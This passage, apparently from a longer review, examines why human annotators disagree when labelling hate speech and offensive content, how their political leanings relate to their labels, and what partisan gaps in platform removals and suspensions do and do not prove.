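The choice of labels also affects where annotators disagree. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, annotators label each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that 42.6 percent of their disagreement is between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with 33 percent if disagreement were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels. These annotators agree that the post is bad but disagree about how bad it is. On a platform that removes hateful posts but allows offensive ones, whether the post stays up depends on which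 of the two labels it gets.

### Resolvable and irreducible disagreement

In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans judge political images, Sirotkina (2026) divides disagreement into resolvable and irreducible kinds. Developers can resolve disagreement that comes from overlapping categories by rewriting the taxonomy and guidelines. They can also improve or filter material that is incomplete or of poor quality, redesign forms that limit what annotators can express, and give more weight to the most accurate annotators when a task has a verifiable answer. Disagreement is irreducible when it follows partisanship, race or gender and reflects a real difference in evaluation. For that kind, Sirotkina recommends keeping the full distribution of answers and predicting how each group would respond.

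Sirotkina warns that the two kinds lie on a continuum and that many disagreements contain both. For example, adding a sentence about metaphors to the instructions would resolve the vote on the Fox News tweet, but whoever writes it has to decide how much violent imagery to allow in political speech, and people disagree about that too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy requiring a model's outputs to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making this vague wording precise would require choosing whose idea of equality to follow.

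Much of the disagreement about offensive language may be irreducible. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity as reasons annotators disagree. According to Xu and Jurgens's summary, subjectivity was the dominant cause. That finding depends on somebody reading each text and judging why others disagreed about it, which is also a subjective task.

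### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

A developer can decide in advance whether to invite differences of opinion. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

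Descriptive labels work like a survey. Researchers can use them to study who objects to what, to train models on the distribution of opinions, or to estimate how acceptable a decision would be to users. But a survey needs a proper sample, and most datasets have only a few annotators per text. One study recruited 641 people but had them label only 15 texts. Descriptive labels are also a poor basis for a classifier meant to enforce one policy, because each annotator has in effect applied a different one.

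Prescriptive labels suit that purpose. When two annotators disagree under a written rule, either one of them has misapplied it or the rule has a gap, and the developer can correct the label or the rule. These labels provide little evidence of public opinion, because the annotators weren't asked for their own views. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators have chosen neither approach. Anyone who trains on such a dataset can't tell whether "harmful" on the tweet about Black Lives Matter means that it broke a rule or that an annotator disliked it.

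To compare the approaches, they randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, shown in the table, is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
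| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Pairs of annotators who gave their own views disagreed about 26 percent of the time, while pairs who had detailed guidelines disagreed about 6 percent of the time. Careless clicks can therefore explain only a small part of the 26 percent, unless the guidelines also made people more careful.

The short definition did not improve agreement, and an earlier German experiment had a similar result. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 tweets each from the European refugee crisis. Twenty-five of the participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the rest saw no definition. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Even the researchers, who knew the standard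 definitions, reached only 0.38 when they labelled the tweets themselves. They give "Refugees will live off our money" as an example of a statement that is clearly a generalisation but may or may not be hate speech, and a one-paragraph definition does not settle which.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

Detailed guidelines usually break a rule into features, such as a slur or a threat. Developers can then ask annotators only whether each feature is present and let software work out whether the text breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same answer as asking annotators directly whether the text breaks the rule.

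The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartments and a set of guidelines for forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They used 2,000 images or comments for each code. For each item, 20 people who hadn't seen the code said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

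Annotators found fewer violations when they knew they were judging whether a rule was broken than when they only described features. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for comments and clothing, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Part of it could come from the formula that converted descriptions into violations, since a single mistaken "yes" on any of three features counted as one. But the formula can't explain the whole gap, because people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, may harm someone.

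The evidence is weakest for text, which matters most here. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the meals but on only 3.5 percent of the comments, and a test with the usual 5 percent threshold could flag that many by chance. When the researchers told the first group that the question was whether a comment was "respectful", the share of comments with significant differences rose to about 10 percent, so a lack of context did not explain why the groups differed. None of the codes concerned politics.

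The difference carried over into trained models. In all four settings, models trained on the feature labels wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on verdicts. On the comments, switching a small language model to verdict labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 percent, while replacing it with a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1 percent. If this holds for political speech, a platform that asks annotators "Does this post dehumanise anyone?" will end up with a harsher classifier than one that asks "Does this post break our rule against dehumanising people?"

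Separate questions help, though, because they show where a disagreement lies. In *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text. The first is whether the text targets someone over a protected characteristic. Others cover slurs, dehumanising language, incitement, calls for exclusion, whether the writer endorses the message or is only quoting it, and whether a reasonable member of the group would feel attacked. The model answers each question in a separate run, without seeing its other answers, and never has to say whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree, a short series of branching yes-or-no tests, then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

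The first question might settle how to classify the tweet that called Black Lives Matter a cult. Race is a protected characteristic, but a political movement isn't. From the model's answer, a moderator could see whether it had treated an attack on the movement as an attack on Black people, which a single hatefulness score would not show.

Girón and colleagues trained the tree on each dataset's existing labels instead of writing the final rule themselves, because a fixed rule would impose one definition of hate speech on data that people had labelled under another. This partly addresses the problem with the any-of-three formula, since a tree trained on lenient labels can learn to be lenient. It also leaves the definition of hate speech to whoever labelled the training data.

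The reported gains need some discounting. On HateXplain, one small model's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.81 when it used the checklist instead of answering directly. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the checklist prompts included worked examples and the tree had learned from labelled data, while the direct prompt had neither. The checklist also did worse than models trained in the ordinary way when both were tested on the dataset used for training. On unfamiliar datasets, it did better for five of eight models after training on HateXplain, but worse for all eight after training on Measuring Hate Speech, a larger dataset.

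### Inferring the rule an annotator applies

Annotators can explain their own labels, but this takes time, and people often don't know why they decided as they did. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer the explanation from the labels. They first had a language model list everything relevant to safety in a large set of chatbot conversations, then merged the results into 483 concepts, such as ammunition. Software marks which concepts appear in each text, and an algorithm looks for a simple rule over those concepts that reproduces one annotator's labels, for example "unsafe if the text mentions A and B, or C". Any text that doesn't meet the rule's conditions counts as safe.

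As a check, they told one model annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rule inferred for each annotator didn't rely on the topic that annotator had been told to treat as safe.

The paper also reports how often five language models disagreed when labelling the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and chatbot responses. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the examples. The dataset comes without detailed guidelines, so the labels depended largely on how each model interpreted "safe". The paper estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled BeaverTails. That is a guess, since it applies a result about models, none of them recent, to human annotators.

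The inferred rules matched 71 to 83 percent of the model annotators' labels on new examples. Two annotators differ on only 10 to 20 percent of examples, so rules with this error rate can explain those disagreements only roughly, and some apparent differences between annotators may just be errors in the rules. The method is more convincing where a pattern also makes sense to someone reading the conversations.

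Several such patterns turned up in a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some called it unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, which suggests that they had misunderstood the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this second pattern to an ambiguous policy, which didn't specify whether deflecting was good enough. The pattern could equally reflect a difference of values. If a user insults immigrants and the chatbot changes the subject to the weather, some people will call that tactful and others complicit. The inferred rule identifies the annotators who object to deflection but, as Oesterling and colleagues concede, not their reasons.

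### Objections that don't fit on the form

The labels miss some disagreement because the form has no place to record it. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied 5,372 optional comments that annotators left while rating 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts behind them. The 637 annotators scored how harmful each image was to them and to others, and could say whether it was biased, violent or sexually explicit.

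Many annotators wrote comments objecting to something other than the image. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," one wrote, although the instructions put the image first. Others were frightened by distorted faces, or by red paint that looked like blood, in pictures that broke no safety rule. One annotator wrote that it was "extremely offensive to put one group of people as a terrorist". That person could tick "biased" on the form, but the tick would look the same as one from another annotator, who complained of unfairness to men.

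The question about harm to "others" didn't specify which others. Someone rating a picture of a political rally could be thinking of the people in it, their opponents, or the public. Two annotators with the same opinion of the picture could then give different scores.

The comments are better evidence that these objections exist than of how common they are, because annotators commented on only about 17 percent of the images they rated. A third of the annotators never commented, while 90 left more than 20 comments each. Adding options to the form would capture more objections, but someone would still have to decide which should count as harm.

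### Who writes the guidelines

With detailed guidelines, annotators can reach a kappa of 0.78 on a question that would otherwise divide them. That figure measures how consistently they applied the guidelines, and guidelines that said the opposite about every disputed post might have produced the same agreement. Suppose one company tells its annotators that calling a political movement a cult attacks its members, while another tells its annotators that this is criticism of an organisation. Both could report a kappa of 0.78, but their classifiers would disagree about the tweet on Black Lives Matter, and neither company's labels would show that the public is divided.

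Written rules can also change what people say should happen to a post. In the German experiment, participants who saw no definition called 40 percent of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 18 percent. Those who saw Twitter's definition called 33 percent hate speech and wanted to ban 33 percent, and they answered the two questions differently in fewer than 4 percent of cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. The participants may also have thought the question about banning referred to Twitter's rules, since the definition came from there.

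Better guidelines move the dispute from the annotators to the people who write the rules. One benefit is that users can read a published rule and argue with it, which they can't do with the unstated opinions of ten strangers. The annotators' own politics should also affect the labels less. But far fewer people take part in the decision, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. A company could check how far its rule departs from public opinion by asking a separate sample of people for their own views of the same posts.

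Guidelines also never cover everything. Facebook's ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and a moderator who sees a new slogan still has to guess what the guideline writers would have wanted. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied with each label. If the company then changes its rule about movements and cults, it can find the labels that depended on the old one. If annotators keep citing different guidelines for the same kind of post, the writers know which passages to rewrite, though they still have to decide what the new version should allow.

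## How far annotators' politics predict their labels

When guidelines don't settle a case, annotators use their own judgment, which may reflect their party when the post is political. Researchers test this by asking annotators about their politics and comparing the answers with their labels. They usually find some connection, but its size varies widely and its direction depends on the post.

### Fifteen posts and 641 Americans

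Much of this research builds on *Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021). They had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then asked them about their politics and attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Another five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and the last five were harmless posts with swear words.

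The more conservative participants were, the less offensive (r = −0.37) and less racist (r = −0.44) they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If participants were simply either liberal or conservative, an r of −0.37 would mean that a randomly chosen liberal rated these posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen conservative did about seven times in ten. Conservatives found the swear words more offensive (r = 0.17), which means that the conservative in such a pair would give the higher rating about six times in ten. Conservatives were also slightly more likely to rate the dialect posts as racist (r = 0.08), but that result was just short of statistical significance.

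A classifier trained only on conservatives' labels would probably be more lenient toward anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing than one trained only on liberals' labels.

The strongest predictor was a scale of racist beliefs (r = −0.51 for the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts), but that result is partly circular. People seldom find a post offensive when they agree with it, and the scale counts denying racial inequality as a racist belief, while one of the posts begins "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal".

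These figures probably overstate the role of politics in ordinary labelling. The researchers picked the 15 posts by hand to fit clearly into one type each, and they averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which reduces the effect of careless answers. Their second study was more like a normal annotation project, with 173 people rating 571 posts from existing datasets and six ratings per post. In that study, political leaning had no significant association with ratings of the anti-Black posts, although the racist-beliefs scale still did. The link with conservatism became clearer for posts in African American English, perhaps because some of these posts now contained swear words or slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed.

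### An audit of nine classifiers

Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, studied real political argument instead of hand-picked posts. They first ran nine classifiers on three million comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. This noise audit needed no correct labels because it measured only how much the classifiers disagreed with each other.

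The nine classifiers differed a lot, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.27 depending on the channel. Nearly half the comments were flagged by none of them, and only 0.03 percent were flagged by all nine. About 17.5 percent were flagged by exactly one, so whether those comments stayed up would depend on which classifier the operator used.

Annotators' politics may explain none of the disagreement among the nine models. Eight were versions of one language model, each trained on a different public dataset, and the datasets' creators defined offensiveness differently. In one dataset, 83 percent of the texts were labeled offensive, compared with 9 percent in another. Models trained on such different data would disagree about YouTube comments even if all the annotators had the same politics.

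### Democrats, Republicans and independents

For the human part of the study, the researchers chose 2,310 comments, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. In a trial run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 66 percent of participants were Democrats and 23 percent were Republicans, so the researchers set quotas. They planned for 20 people per comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents.

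They then took the majority label within each group and compared the groups. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair.

| Groups compared | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

On general politics, Democrats and Republicans agreed slightly less with each other than either did with independents. On abortion, their agreement fell almost to chance. Republicans and independents still agreed to some extent on abortion, so Democrats were the outliers.

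For guns, kappa was near zero for all three pairs of groups. That is even more dramatic than the other results, but harder to believe. Each comment could only be labeled offensive or not, so whenever the two parties disagreed, the independents had to side with one of them. If partisan disagreement were driving the labels, the independents would probably have matched at least one party more often than chance. These values look more like noise, though they could also mean that one label was very rare among these comments, which lowers kappa.

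Some of the differences fit what Sap and colleagues found. Among general comments containing the word "fuck", Republicans marked 94 percent as offensive and Democrats 88 percent. Democrats, but not Republicans, objected to a comment that had no swearing but dismissed the danger of Covid as fear-mongering. The parties were closer on what to do about offensive comments. Each wanted to keep 23 percent of the general comments it found offensive off social media, compared with 17 percent for independents.

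### Guessing what offends the other side

The same annotators also predicted whether members of the other two groups would find each comment offensive, a method called vicarious annotation. If these predictions were accurate, a developer who couldn't find enough Republican annotators could ask Democrats to predict how Republicans would label the comments.

Trying to predict another political group's labels brought annotators little or no closer to those labels than giving their own opinions did. On general politics, Democrats' predictions of Republicans' labels agreed with the actual labels at a kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.34 for the Democrats' own opinions. Republicans predicting Democrats' labels made a similar gain of 0.04. Independents' predictions of Republicans' labels had a kappa of 0.35, lower than the 0.39 for their own opinions.

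People predicting what would offend another group often agreed with each other, which makes the method risky as well as weak. Democrats and independents had a kappa of 0.49 on what would offend Republicans, higher than either group's agreement with the Republicans themselves. On abortion, Republicans and independents reached 0.57 on what would offend Democrats, yet their predictions matched the Democrats' labels no better than chance. A shared stereotype would produce this pattern. Weerasooriya and colleagues warn that a panel of Democrats and independents could look reliable in predicting what offends Republicans and still be wrong.

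They also conclude that Republicans understand other groups least and are the least understood by them. The evidence for this is weaker, because the gap between Republicans' and independents' scores for predictions about Democrats was modest (0.38 and 0.46), and independents already hold opinions closer to Democrats'.

### How united each group is

Comparing majorities hides the splits inside each group. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between individual annotators instead. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the members of each group and a similar coefficient between its members and everyone else. They did this for the YouTube comments and a second set of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan.

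| Group | YouTube: with each other | YouTube: with others | Second set: with each other | Second set: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Democrats agreed with each other only slightly more than they did with non-Democrats. Republicans agreed with each other slightly less than they did with non-Republicans, although none of the Republican results on the YouTube comments was statistically significant. Independents agreed with each other the most, even though the group includes people who lean toward either party.

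All these values are far below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Belonging to the same party evidently does little to make two annotators agree. A developer who recruits a politically mixed panel can keep one party from dominating, but members of the same party will still disagree with each other.

Splitting the groups further by gender gives less stable results. In both datasets, Republican women agreed with each other more than with outsiders, while Republican men agreed with each other less than with outsiders. Democratic men were more united than expected on the YouTube comments but much less united on the second dataset. Dividing annotators into smaller groups is likely to produce a few that look distinctive by chance, so a pattern found in only one dataset is weak evidence.

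### What a small effect means in practice

More recently, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, collected nearly 100,000 X posts from the 2024 US presidential election. They had people label 1,000 of them, with three annotators per post. Annotators could apply any of five labels: "Conspiracy", "Sensationalism", "Hate Speech", "Speculation" and "Satire".

Annotators' ideology was most strongly associated with their use of the label "Speculation" (Cramér's V = 0.27), followed by "Hate Speech" (V = 0.17), and only weakly with "Conspiracy" (V = 0.06). Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. For a yes-or-no label, V squared is the share of the variation in labels that the grouping accounts for, so ideology accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in "Speculation" and 3 percent in "Hate Speech". Annotators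 further to the right applied "Hate Speech" more often, with a rank correlation (rho) of about 0.14, and "Speculation" slightly less often.

Effects of this size can matter, even though they sound negligible. If two equally large groups of annotators applied a label to half of all posts overall, a V of 0.27 would mean that one group applied it to 63.5 percent of posts and the other to 36.5 percent. If they labeled only 10 percent of posts as hate speech overall, a V of 0.17 would mean about 15 percent for one group and 5 percent for the other, a threefold difference. Even then, the best guess for any single annotator's answer would always be "not hate speech", whichever group the annotator came from.

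The direction is the opposite of what one might expect from the anti-Black posts. This may be because the definition of hate speech covered libel and slander as well as hostility based on identity. Posts about an election contain plenty of abuse aimed at candidates, and conservatives may have objected more to abuse of their own candidates.

The result is weak evidence about conservatives as a group, although the tests are good evidence that the individual annotators differed from each other. Only 34 people did the labelling, and three of them were Republicans. Five called themselves conservative, and only one very conservative. Each annotator labelled about 88 posts on average, and the statistical tests treated the roughly 3,000 judgments as independent, even though one conservative with an unusually broad idea of hate speech would have contributed dozens of labels in the same direction.

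### Questions about what a text says

*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a larger and better balanced study, found that annotators' politics were a much weaker predictor of their labels. It recruited 201 annotators, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. For each of 2,000 YouTube comments about Covid vaccines, one annotator from each group answered three questions: whose experience the comment described, whether that person had been vaccinated, and whether the comment expressed regret about it.

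Affiliation made a significant difference only to the question of whose experience it was, arguably the least political of the three. That difference was tiny (the test statistic implies a V of about 0.04), and Democrats and Republicans agreed more on this question (kappa 0.51) than on regret (0.42). The test compares how often each group used each answer, so it would miss a disagreement in which both parties labeled regret equally often but in different comments. Still, although vaccines divided Americans bitterly, the parties agreed more on regret than they did on offensiveness in general political comments.

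The questions annotators were asked may explain the contrast. The vaccine annotators had to judge what a writer meant, not whether the comment was offensive. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, isolated that kind of reading in an experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short sentences about a party's policy and chose whether the party was in favour, against or taking no position. Some saw a clear sentence, such as one saying that Republicans wanted to make immigration more difficult. Others saw a vague one, such as one saying that Republicans had remarked that many immigrants were crossing the border.

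People far from the party on the left-right scale read its position in the clear sentences as accurately as people close to it. The vague sentences produced differences of about 10 percentage points in the Netherlands and 5 in the United States, but these depended on how the researchers scored the answers and weren't consistently in the predicted direction. Replacing the party's name with "X" didn't reduce the effect of ideology.

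Moderation involves both kinds of judgment, since an annotator has to work out what a post means and then decide whether that is harmful. On this evidence, politics affects the decision about harm more than the interpretation, at least when the wording is plain. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because nobody in these two studies rated the same texts for offensiveness. Slogans such as "From the river to the sea" are also far from plain, so an annotator's politics could affect how they interpret them too.

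### Similar priorities, different cut-offs

Partisans agree more than they think, even about which posts platforms should remove. In December 2023, during the war in Gaza, Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a social media platform (*Illusory interparty disagreement*, 2024). Each participant read four descriptions of a user's posts. The researchers randomly varied the posts' target (Black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people), severity and author. Participants decided whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account.

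Republicans and Democrats had similar priorities. Both were more willing to act against speech targeting Black people or Jews than against speech targeting white people, and both became stricter as the language became more severe. Neither was more lenient toward writers from its own party. The only clear difference was over speech against Palestinians, which Democrats gave higher priority than speech against white people, while Republicans treated the two alike.

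The parties differed mainly in how much they wanted to remove. For most kinds of post, Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act, and the gap reached 25 points for removing dehumanising posts. If both parties rank posts in the same order, a platform could build one classifier and would only have to decide where to set the threshold.

Participants didn't realise how much they agreed. When asked what a typical member of the other party would do, Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people, Jews or Palestinians, and overestimated how often they would remove posts attacking white people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts attacking white people or Jews. They were fairly accurate about posts attacking Black people and Palestinians, possibly because Democrats' support for removing those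 was so high that it was hard to overestimate. These errors resemble the ones in the YouTube study, where people shared mistaken beliefs about what offends the other side.

But the experiment left out the hardest part of an annotator's job, which is deciding whether a sentence merely criticises someone or dehumanises them. Participants were told how severe the posts were. Two people can agree that dehumanising posts should come down and still disagree about nearly every post that might qualify.

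Other surveys partly support these findings. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 2,622 Germans and Americans nearly 21,000 invented posts. They found that the type and severity of the message mattered more than its context, and saw signs that partisans favoured their own side. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) report the result of their ten-country study in its title, *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*.

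The gap over how much to remove also extends beyond hate speech. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed Americans false headlines that suited one party or the other. Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship. Democrats showed some tendency to leave up false headlines that helped their own party. A moderation team could therefore agree that a headline is false and still split along party lines over whether to remove it.

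### Disagreement inside a community

A common response to biased labels is to hire annotators from the group that a post targets, because they are assumed to be able to tell an insult from a joke between friends. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this on the n-word, the b-word and a slur for gay men, all of which members of the targeted groups have reclaimed for themselves. For each word, members of the community it targets judged whether each of 100 texts should be reported as hate speech.

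The annotators agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay men and 0.21 for the b-word. The annotators usually didn't know who had written a text, which matters a great deal with these words, but that explains only part of the disagreement. Agreement on whether to report a text was still low when they were told to assume that the writer belonged to the community (alpha of 0.18) or was an outsider (0.15).

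The annotators were also more alike than most members of these communities. The researchers recruited them through organisations for Black, queer and women AI researchers, partly to keep their education and knowledge of the field similar. In interviews, seven annotators linked their judgments to their family, upbringing and past experience with the words.

Chance and colleagues had only 21 annotators, so they make no claim about these communities at large. They also didn't train the annotators, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the questions. Their results are still a reason not to treat one Black annotator, or one Republican, as representative of the group. Such annotators may know things that outsiders don't, but others in the group may know them too and reach the opposite conclusion.

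### From group averages to individual labels

Inferring something about individuals from figures about groups is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the United States. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

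Even when groups of annotators differ on average, individual members may not label like their group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing annotators' demographic groups improves predictions of their individual labels. They trained a model with a separate output for each of 5,002 Americans, who had each rated about 22 online comments for toxicity. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

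Giving the model the annotators' real groups didn't improve its predictions. For women's labels, its F1 was 62.2 without any group information, 62.3 with the real gender groups and 62.4 with the random ones. Results with the real groups showed no statistically significant difference from either alternative for any of the four characteristics.

Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test politics, which may be more closely tied to judgments about political posts than age or education is. Their model had also already learned each annotator's habits from that person's own labels. A developer who knows only an annotator's party might still get some help from it, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can serve as a starting guess. But with an r of −0.37, that guess would be wrong about many individuals, and with an r of 0.08 it would be almost useless.

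Group differences matter even though they predict individual answers badly. A classifier learns from thousands of labels at once, and over that many labels individual quirks largely cancel out while a group's consistent lean remains. In the earlier example of two groups that call 15 percent and 5 percent of posts hate speech, 100,000 labels from the first group would include about 15,000 marked "hate speech", and 100,000 labels on the same posts from the second would include about 5,000.

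## Partisan differences in moderation records and what they prove

If annotators' politics skew thousands of labels, they might also skew what platforms take down. Politicians often cite a gap in removals between the two sides as proof that this happens, but a count of removals alone can't separate at least four possible causes. One side may break the rules more often, or the rules may forbid more of what one side likes to say. Moderators and classifiers may be stricter with one side, or users may report one side's posts more, so that moderators see more of them.

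### The base-rate argument

Suppose two political camps each publish 1,000 posts. Ten percent of Camp A's posts and 5 percent of Camp B's break the platform's rule. These shares are the base rates. For both camps, the classifier catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other posts.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 100 | 50 |
| Violations removed (90%) | 90 | 45 |
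| Acceptable posts removed (2%) | 18 | 19 |
| Total removed | 108 | 64 |

The classifier removes 69 percent more posts from Camp A than from Camp B, although its error rates are the same for both. Camp B could use the same table to complain, because 30 percent of its removed posts were acceptable, compared with 17 percent of Camp A's.

With these base rates, an operator could equalise the totals only by treating the camps differently. To bring Camp A down to 64 removals, it could leave up 44 more of A's violations, so that it caught 46 percent of A's violations but still 90 percent of B's. To bring Camp B up to 108, it could remove 44 more of B's acceptable posts, which would raise B's false positive rate from 2 to 6.6 percent.

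Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, borrow two criteria from research on algorithmic fairness that capture the difference. Independence requires the same chance of removal for both sides:

P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

Separation requires this only among posts that are alike in every respect that could justify removal, which the formula calls J:

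P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

The example fails the first test, with rates of 10.8 percent and 6.4 percent, but passes the second. Jiang and colleagues consider separation the better test for moderation because removal is supposed to depend on a post's content. Using it still requires someone to decide what belongs in J and then measure it.

### Where the base rates come from

A platform has to estimate its base rates by paying people to label a sample of posts. If those people lean one way politically, their bias will skew the estimates, and the calculation won't show it.

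Suppose that only 5 percent of each camp's posts really break the rule, but the annotators dislike Camp A and also mark 50 of its acceptable posts as violations. Camp A's base rate in the labels is now 10 percent. A classifier trained on these labels could again remove 108 and 64 posts, and an audit against the same labels would again find identical error rates for the two camps. Yet the classifier would remove 63 of Camp A's 950 acceptable posts (6.6 percent) and 19 of Camp B's 950 (2 percent).

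With contested political speech, people disagree about whether a post really breaks the rule. The annotators could answer that the 50 posts do break it and that Camp A is too partisan to see it. The classifier's error rates can't settle that argument because calculating them assumes that the annotators' labels are correct. It would be more promising to measure violations with judges whom Camp A has some reason to trust.

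### Violations that both parties recognise

Two studies of Twitter, now X, attempt this. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises the first, which Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

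The researchers then looked at the news each group had shared in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, ranging from mainstream outlets to fake news. Because fact-checkers might lean left, they also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Seven other datasets, some from outside the United States, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

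The balanced panels are the strongest part of the design because they make it hard to attribute the difference in behaviour to the politics of fact-checkers. However, the panels rated whole sites rather than individual posts, so a link to an accurate article on a distrusted site still counted as low quality.

The evidence that this behaviour led to the suspensions is weaker. Twitter may have suspended many of these accounts for something else. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, it announced that it had suspended more than 70,000 accounts for spreading the QAnon conspiracy theory. Suspensions also need not rise in proportion to links, so the similarity between the fourfold difference in links and the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions is little evidence that one caused the other.

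Balanced panels also can't show that the rule was fair. Appel, Pan and Roberts found that partisans can agree a headline is false and still disagree about removing it. Similarly, a Republican could accept every rating in Mosleh's study and still object to suspending anyone on that basis. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Mosleh and colleagues argue that neutral enforcement of rules against misinformation should be expected to produce unequal suspensions. They don't rule out that Twitter was also biased.

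Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked more closely at individual posts. They used Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, which publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Their data covered 218,382 notes that users proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024, 60 percent of them on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 70 percent were on Republicans' posts, or 2.3 for every one on a Democrat's post.

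Renault and colleagues drew a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the" and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought X. This is evidence against the obvious objection that X has more Republicans. The other obvious objection is that Democrats write most of the notes.

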